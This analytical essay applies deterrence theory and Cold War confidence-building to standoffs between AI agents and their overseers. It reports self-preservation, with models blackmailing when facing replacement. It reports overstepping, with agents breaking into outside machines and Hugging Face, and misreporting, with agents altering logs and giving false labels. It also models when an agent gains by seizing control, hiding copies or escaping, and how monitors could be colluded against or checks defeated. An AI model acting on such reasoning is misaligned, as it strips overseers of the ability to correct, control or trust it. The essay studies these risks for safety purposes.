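*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) describes an agent that cares only about its own reward. The agent earns one unit of reward at each step while it is running, and at each step its overseers have a fixed chance *p* of shutting it down permanently. It can also take control by giving up *C* units of reward once, after which nobody can shut it down. Its patience, *γ*, is how much it values a reward one step later relative to the same reward now.

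Cooperating is worth 1/(1 − *γ*(1 − *p*)) to the agent, and taking control is worth *γ*/(1 − *γ*) − *C*, where *C* is what the agent loses by taking control. With *γ* at 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, cooperation is worth about 50 units and control is worth 99 before subtracting *C*, so the agent gains by taking control if *C* is less than about 49. With *γ* at 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown, *C* must be less than about 3.7. With *γ* at 0.5, the agent discounts the future so heavily that it prefers to cooperate even with a 50% chance of shutdown at each step.

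Saklakov then lets the overseers either trust the agent or shut it down first. He concludes that stable peace is impossible unless fighting would leave the agent worse off, because otherwise the overseers will foresee an attack and pre-empt it. An aligned agent meets this condition only because Saklakov assigns it an enormous penalty for confrontation, so the model doesn't show how to build such an agent.

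Two of the model's assumptions may make conflict look more likely than it is. One is that a takeover always succeeds. Suppose instead that an attempt can fail, that failure means permanent shutdown, and that trying has no other downside. The patient agent facing a 1% risk per step should then try only if its chance of success is above about 51%, because a 51% chance of gaining 99 units from a takeover is worth roughly the 50 units it could expect from cooperating.

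The other assumption is that the risk of shutdown stays the same even when the overseers trust the agent. If trust reduced that risk to zero, cooperation would be worth 100 units to the patient agent, one more than taking control, even if the takeover lost the agent nothing and was certain to work. Saklakov's agent would therefore take control only to remove the threat of shutdown, so it is not greedy in Glaser's sense. A real agent might also want the resources that control would bring.

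If the shutdown risk can change, the result is close to Schelling's gradual spiral. At a risk of 0.1% per step, the same agent would need about a 92% chance of success before it tried to take over, but at 10% it would need only about 9%. If suspicious overseers raised the risk from 1% to 10%, they could push the agent into attempting a takeover that it would otherwise have decided against. In practice, many shutdowns are temporary, so the agent would have less reason to attempt a takeover than it does in this calculation.

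### Who is running out of time

Today the overseers are better placed to act first. If they pause an agent by mistake, they lose some work but can restart the agent. Because a mistaken pause does little harm, they may pause an agent on weak evidence, which gives the agent more reason to expect it. Pausing will become more disruptive if companies and governments come to depend on agents for essential work.

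Goldstein expects AI to gain power over time, which gives people a motive for preventive war. But a particular agent may lose power over time, because its developers will probably replace it with a newer model. Goldstein draws on the political scientist Jack Levy, who holds that a declining side compares what it would lose by waiting with what it would lose by fighting now. An agent that expects to be replaced tomorrow may lose everything by waiting, so even a 5% chance of escape could look better than none. The models in Anthropic's blackmail test faced replacement within hours. People might therefore have a reason to act soon because AI in general is getting stronger, while the agent they oversee has one because it is about to be replaced. An agent would not have this reason if it were content to hand its work to a successor, or cared more about obeying than continuing.

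### Copies as a second-strike capability

In a passage quoted by Econlib, Schelling says that two duellists would gain nothing by shooting early if both were sure of "living long enough to shoot back with unimpaired aim". If stored copies raised the payoff for being attacked in Goldstein's stag hunt from 0 to 0.05, restraint would require only 33% confidence that the other side will also hold back, instead of 50%. At 0.1, restraint would be at least as good as attacking whatever the other side does. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post about rivalry between states and AI companies, makes a similar point about nuclear retaliation, but adds that no real second strike is perfectly secure.

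The effect of a copy depends on who holds it. If the overseers keep it, shutdown is less final, but the agent can't retaliate because it can do nothing until they choose to run it again. A copy hidden on someone else's computer is more like a missile submarine, because it could act after the original was gone. But making a hidden copy is among the things overseers fear most, and finding one would give them a strong reason to shut down every copy they could reach. Jervis also warns that a side can use its invulnerability to exploit others. Neither kind of copy is much use to an agent whose task is due tonight, or to one that mainly fears retraining.

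The overseers can have a second-strike capability, such as backups the agent can't reach and hardware they can unplug. If they can stop the agent and repair the damage after it misbehaves, they have time to investigate a strange command before reacting. A backup of the company's records doesn't threaten a well-behaved agent, so it is one of the few precautions here that are plainly defensive. Jervis thinks the safest arrangement is for each side to lose little if the other cheats but a great deal if cooperation breaks down. Overseers with good backups who still depended on the agent's work would be in that position.

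### Where the comparison begins and ends

Goldstein's argument applies only to AI systems in a middle range of power. Salib and Goldstein (2026) describe these systems as having some chance of escaping control but facing a real risk in an all-out conflict.

The military comparison starts to apply once overseers can no longer be sure that a shutdown will work. Until then, an agent may resist, blackmail someone or hide a file, but its overseers have time to investigate, much as Britain did behind the Channel. The chance of success at which an agent becomes dangerous depends on what it expects to happen if it does nothing. The patient agent in Saklakov's model might wait for a 50% chance, while one facing certain replacement might try at 5%. To act first, the agent must also be able to foresee a shutdown. Salib and Goldstein note that a system without strategic reasoning might be easy to turn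 off even if it were otherwise very capable, while one that could anticipate the attempt might spread copies of itself across the internet in advance.

Salib and Goldstein judged existing systems too weak for such a conflict before the break-ins by Claude models came to light. The break-ins make that judgement less certain, because they show that agents can gain access to machines outside their overseers' control. But an agent would also have to keep a copy of itself running there without anyone finding and removing it, which is much harder. An agent might also try this because it wrongly believed it could succeed, so some of the behaviour that the comparison predicts could appear before agents are strong enough to gain from it.

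The comparison stops applying once people can no longer seriously harm the AI system by acting first. The system would then have no reason to fear a surprise attack, and its treatment of people would depend on what it wanted from them. Salib and Goldstein argue that this point may come later than the system's abilities suggest. A system that was better than people at everything might still gain by leaving them the work in which its advantage was smallest, just as a lawyer who types faster than her assistant may still leave the typing to him, so it would lose something by destroying them. MIRI's researchers disagree because they expect such a system to find a more efficient way to get that work done.

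## Can people and AI agents reassure each other?

A side that fears a first strike can wait if it has good reason to believe that none is coming. A promise is rarely enough, because a side planning an attack would make the same promise. A better way to reassure is a costly signal, an action that is much harder for a hostile side to take than for a peaceful one.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its neighbour is peaceful. If 90% of both peaceful and hostile neighbours would promise peace, hearing the promise leaves the estimate at 50%. But if 60% of peaceful neighbours and only 10% of hostile ones would pull their tanks back from the border, seeing the tanks leave raises the estimate to 86%. General Perroots unintentionally sent this kind of signal during Able Archer 83, when he kept American air forces in Europe at their usual alert level.

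Most Cold War reassurance was less dramatic. The two sides agreed on ways to explain odd events, announce tests and keep their crews from frightening each other.

### What the superpowers agreed

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a 3,000-word message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took more than 12 hours to process, according to *In Case of Emergency, the Washington-Moscow Hotline Turns 50*. By then a second message had arrived. The Washington-Moscow hotline, set up in 1963, cut the delay to minutes. It used teleprinters rather than a telephone. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* explains that leaders would have relied too much on rapid translation over a telephone, while text gave them time to read and think.

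In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, the United States used the hotline to explain fleet movements in the Mediterranean that Moscow might have thought hostile. A false explanation would have been just as easy to send, but both governments wanted to stay out of the war, and the fleet's later movements would show whether the explanation was true.

A hotline also helps only if the two sides use it. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that crashed in Pakistan. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) recounts that India didn't use its hotlines and acknowledged the launch 48 hours later at a press conference. The models in Kenneth Payne's war games never admitted to an accident.

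The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement set rules for how American and Soviet crews behaved near each other. Soviet ships had been shouldering American ones aside and shining lights at their bridges to blind the crews, and American crews were also at fault. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed while making dangerously low passes over an American aircraft carrier. The agreement listed forbidden behaviour, gave crews a set of signals, required a few days' notice of dangerous activities, and set up an annual review. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it also required surveillance ships to keep a safe distance from whatever they were watching. Neither navy had to trust the other or guess its intentions, because a captain could see whether a ship was too close.

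The annual review mattered most when relations were bad. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules six times in about a week around one American ship. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how the head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's meeting. A legal adviser replied that the meeting existed to deal with violations, so the Americans went to Moscow. In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman said that patterns of Soviet harassment had stopped once his side raised them, and that American crews had changed how they approached Soviet bombers. The agreement could restrain reckless crews, but it didn't prevent planned provocations, such as the mock bombing run that American naval aircraft made over the Kuril Islands that same year.

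Under the 1988 missile-launch agreement, each side gives at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of a long-range land-based or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the launch and impact areas. A 1971 agreement had covered only launches that left the country in the other side's direction. Radar operators can check a notice against the missile's actual flight. But a notice doesn't prove that a launch is harmless. A similar agreement between India and Pakistan allows several launches in one announced period, which Alberque and colleagues say can deepen fears of a surprise attack disguised as a test.

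Russia says it kept sending notices of missile launches after it stopped implementing the New START arms treaty in 2023. It also warned the United States before it fired its Oreshnik missile at Ukraine in 2024. A more ambitious plan failed when the two countries agreed in 2000 to share early-warning data at a joint centre in Moscow, but disputes over missile defence, funding and liability kept the centre from opening. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements last longer than broad and intrusive ones. Even a modest agreement depends on somebody passing on the notice. In 1995, Norway's warning of a rocket launch did not reach Russian radar crews.

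### An incidents agreement for autonomous weapons

Horowitz proposes an agreement on autonomous systems modelled on the one for ships. Governments would share information about military systems that use machine learning, especially those already in the field, and tell each other when one had an accident. He thinks this would help because it is hard to convince an opponent that a software failure was an accident.

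Horowitz has limited hopes for the new agreement. He thinks even the original reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly. Neither side could be sure how much control software has over the other's drones, because an outside observer can't see this. Governments may also refuse to share information that would help a rival improve its weapons. Horowitz expects the new agreement to work best in peacetime, but the danger is greatest in a crisis.

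Copying the naval agreement more closely and regulating visible behaviour could reduce the first problem. A rule about how close a drone may come to a warship applies whether a person or a program is steering the drone. Both sides would then have the same definition of a violation, though the rule wouldn't reveal what caused one.

### Asking a person, and knowing what is real

For an AI agent, the nearest thing to a hotline is a way to report a conflict to a person who can settle it. Some of Anthropic's coding agents created their own when they made truces and asked a person to rule on their conflicting orders. In the company's review of its cybersecurity incidents, a model that had an approved way to give up on an impossible task used it every time. But in a later experiment, some Claude models kept giving false labels even when they could officially decline.

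The superpowers tested their hotline every day, so both knew it worked. An agent would need similar evidence that somebody reads its messages. It would also need something safe to do while it waits for a reply, such as copying files without deleting the originals.

Governments announce missile tests so that rivals won't mistake them for attacks. This kind of advance notice is harder to use with AI agents, because developers often don't want agents to know when they are being tested. Yet agents that mistook reality for a test have attacked real companies. Marking every real system would not solve this, because agents would then know that any unmarked system was a test.

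Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) suggests marking only a few important statements. A developer would reserve a pair of "honesty tags" to place around a message and commit never to lie deliberately between them. Only designated staff could use the tags, and software would remove them from anything a customer typed. Because the tags would be rare, the model could infer little from their absence. The policy would allow exceptions, such as models that must withstand any possible input, but developers would train those models not to rely on the tags.

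The policy forbids lies, but a tagged statement can still be wrong by mistake. Anthropic's statement that Claude Mythos 5 had no internet access was mistaken, and honesty tags would have given the model even more reason to believe it. Staff would need to check a tagged statement about as carefully as a launch notice.

### Can a model believe a promise?

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and record their preferences, but did not promise to act on them.

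Safety was one of Anthropic's reasons for making its models' retirement less final. In tests, some Claude models had taken harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no "other means of recourse". Anthropic hopes the change will reduce the motive for such actions. It also gives reasons unrelated to safety, including users' attachment to old models and the possibility that models have interests of their own.

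In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement and asked Anthropic to standardize the interview process and give more help to users who would miss it. Anthropic did both. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. Its retirement was unusually gentle. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that paying subscribers can still use it and that it received a newsletter for weekly essays.

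Anthropic calls preserving model weights a small, low-cost step, so its promise to do so is weak evidence of whether the company would treat a model well if doing so were expensive. The promise may still help by making shutdown less of a loss, at least for an agent that wants to keep existing. The announcement includes no test of whether the promise changes models' behaviour, but researchers could run one by repeating the blackmail scenario with and without it.

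The promise can help only if the model believes it. In the original blackmail test, some models reasonably dismissed an assurance about their successor because they couldn't verify it. Forethought notes that developers routinely put models in invented situations, that a customer can pretend to speak for the company, and that no law forbids defrauding an AI. Developers also choose what a model learns from. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* calls this a "very vulnerable epistemic position".

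Suppose a model knows that 10 of every 1,000 offers it receives are sincere. It should give each offer a 1% chance of being sincere. If the developer puts all ten sincere offers between honesty tags and one false offer also appears between them, a tagged offer has a 91% chance of being sincere. With 40 false offers between the tags, the chance falls to 20%.

The less an agent trusts its overseers, the more they would have to offer to persuade it not to try to escape. Suppose an agent values escaping at 100 units and has a 5% chance of succeeding, so that an attempt is worth 5 units to it. If the agent is 91% sure that its overseers will keep their word, an offer of 6 units is enough. If it is only 1% sure, they would have to offer more than 500 units, five times the value it places on escaping.

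Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* argues that a misaligned AI that appears early might prefer a modest reward for cooperating, because it would probably fail if it tried to take over. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood, said in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that the AI doesn't need inner experiences for a deal to work, as long as it responds to incentives.

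*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends deals that both sides can complete and check soon. An agent might reveal a flaw in the way it is monitored in return for computing time it can use immediately, so it would not have to trust a company to keep a promise for ten years.

Developers learn a great deal by deceiving models in tests, so being honest with them would limit what developers can learn. *Being honest with AIs* suggests telling models that some of what they have seen on certain subjects is false, without saying which parts. The models would remain uncertain, which would preserve most of the benefit of deceiving them. Forethought's draft goes further in one area by largely forbidding fake offers of cooperation to models that don't know about the honesty policy. That would make it harder to find out which models would accept a deal and then break it.

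### Contracts, property and the right to sue

Salib and Goldstein think a legal right not to be shut down would do little for peace. They argue that people couldn't convince an AI system that they would still honour the right as the system grew more capable, and that any safety the system gained from it would leave people worse off. They propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which corporations already have.

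Salib and Goldstein propose ordinary business contracts between people and AI systems, rather than a contract not to destroy each other, which would be worthless because nobody would be left to sue after a serious breach. People might provide computing power that a system could use for its own goals, and the system might provide a cure for a cancer. Each side would get something it valued more than what it gave up, and an attack would end all future trade.

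Their prisoner's dilemma shows how much trade this would take. Two peaceful sides get 3,000 each, and a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000, so it gains 2,000 more by attacking. Suppose each trade is worth 1 to each side and an attack would prevent all trade. If both sides expect more than 2,000 trades, each does better by staying peaceful as long as the other does.

The game is then a stag hunt, in which trust still matters. A side that expects an attack does better to attack too, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. With 3,000 expected trades, staying peaceful is the better choice only if a side is more than 50% confident that the other will hold back. With 12,000, about 9% confidence is enough. Trade can therefore make peace the better choice even for a very suspicious side, though misperception is still a danger.

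The obvious objection is that trade would strengthen an AI system that might later attack. Earning money and computing power could make it dangerous sooner, and Goldstein expects sudden shifts in power to cause wars. A greedy system would take the gains and still want more. Salib and Goldstein accept that these rights would not solve every problem, but argue that any later legal duties for AI would depend on them, since a fine, for example, can deter only a system that owns something.

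*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) raises a related worry about populations of AI systems. Suppose aligned systems leave 10% of their resources to people and misaligned ones leave nothing. Monitors catch half of the misaligned systems and confiscate 30% of their resources, so misaligned systems lose 15% on average. That is more than the 10% they save by leaving people nothing, so they die out. But suppose the monitors are AI systems from the same population, and misaligned monitors catch nobody. Once more than a third of the population is misaligned, the average loss drops below 10% and the misaligned systems take over. These numbers are invented, but the tipping point comes from the paper's model. Trading with such a population would be safe only while people could still rely on the monitors.

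*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI systems that can make believable promises by binding themselves to cooperate could also bind themselves to carry out threats, which would help with extortion.

### Suleyman's objection

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, thinks some of this reassurance would create the problem it is meant to solve. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026), he said in an interview that telling models during training that you will protect their welfare makes them "extremely difficult to control", and he called the approach "very dangerous".

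Suleyman (2026) had made the argument at greater length in September, in *A warning about 'model welfare'*. He believes that AI systems have no feelings or preferences of their own. Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution that calls Claude's moral status uncertain, and Suleyman argues that Claude then repeats this uncertainty and people treat it as evidence. He fears that a system trained this way would act as if it were entitled to freedoms and protections. He also criticises the retirement interview with Claude Opus 3.

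His main example is the group of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face while trying to raise a benchmark score. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and altered their logs to hide what they had done. He asks readers to imagine such agents believing that people had unfairly imprisoned them. That worry is fair, but these agents were pursuing a score and do not seem to have been preoccupied with their own survival. One was even told to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath".

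The blackmail research provides some evidence for the mechanism Suleyman describes, since it suggests that what models read about AI affects how they behave. But the training that reduced the blackmail included documents about the principles in Claude's constitution, the text he objects to. This doesn't show that the constitution's passages on welfare are harmless. Training otherwise identical models with and without those passages would be a more direct test.

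The objection is strongest against reassurance that appeals to a model's feelings. It is weaker against a reporting channel or an honest label on a real system, because neither implies that the agent has feelings. Its force against deals is somewhere in between, because an agent that learns to bargain learns to treat its goals as interests that others should make concessions to satisfy.

### What an agent's word is worth

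Overseers need reassurance too, but an AI agent can give false assurances as easily as a government can. *Friend or Foe* (2025) models a game in which a designer doesn't know whether an AI is aligned. The misaligned AI sends each message as often as the aligned one would, so the designer can't use message frequency to tell them apart. *Human-AI Mutualism* finds that if highly capable systems are uncommon, tests don't reveal capability, and hiding it isn't evidence of misalignment.

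An agent could send a stronger signal by giving something up. Reporting a gap in the monitoring system is a much bigger sacrifice for an agent that hopes to escape through it than for one that doesn't. The signal is weaker if the agent may know of a second gap, or if it suspects that the overseers planted the first one as a test.

Overseers can also monitor an agent by reading its written reasoning, as long as that reasoning stays readable. The closest precedent may be the START I treaty of 1991, described by Alberque and colleagues. Missiles broadcast measurements of their own performance during test flights, and the treaty gave each side access to the other's data and allowed encryption only in a few cases. Unlike those measurements, which record what the missile did, an agent's written reasoning can mislead. Punishing an agent for what it writes could also teach it to hide its reasoning,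 which would be rather like encouraging encryption.

Researchers can, to some extent, look past what a model says by altering its internals. When they suppressed one model's internal signs of suspecting a test, it engaged in blackmail, a behavior its good record had not revealed.

Even an imperfect inspection can reassure overseers more than a promise can. Suppose that 1% of agents are hostile, and that an internal check flags 80% of hostile agents and 5% of harmless ones. An agent that passes has only about a 0.2% chance of being hostile. If every agent promises to behave, including the hostile ones, the chance stays at 1%. An agent that fails the check has only a 14% chance of being hostile, so overseers who deleted every agent that failed would mostly be deleting harmless ones. They would do better to pause those agents and investigate. These figures would change if agents learned to defeat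 the check.

The superpowers could study each other's missile data, but an agent can't inspect its overseers. In its draft, Forethought tries to make up for this with logs of every use of the honesty tags, quarterly public reports, and protection for employees who reveal violations. A model would probably learn about these measures from training data the company had chosen. Forethought hopes an advanced model could tell a genuine public record from a fabricated one, or would think a company unlikely to go to the trouble of faking one.
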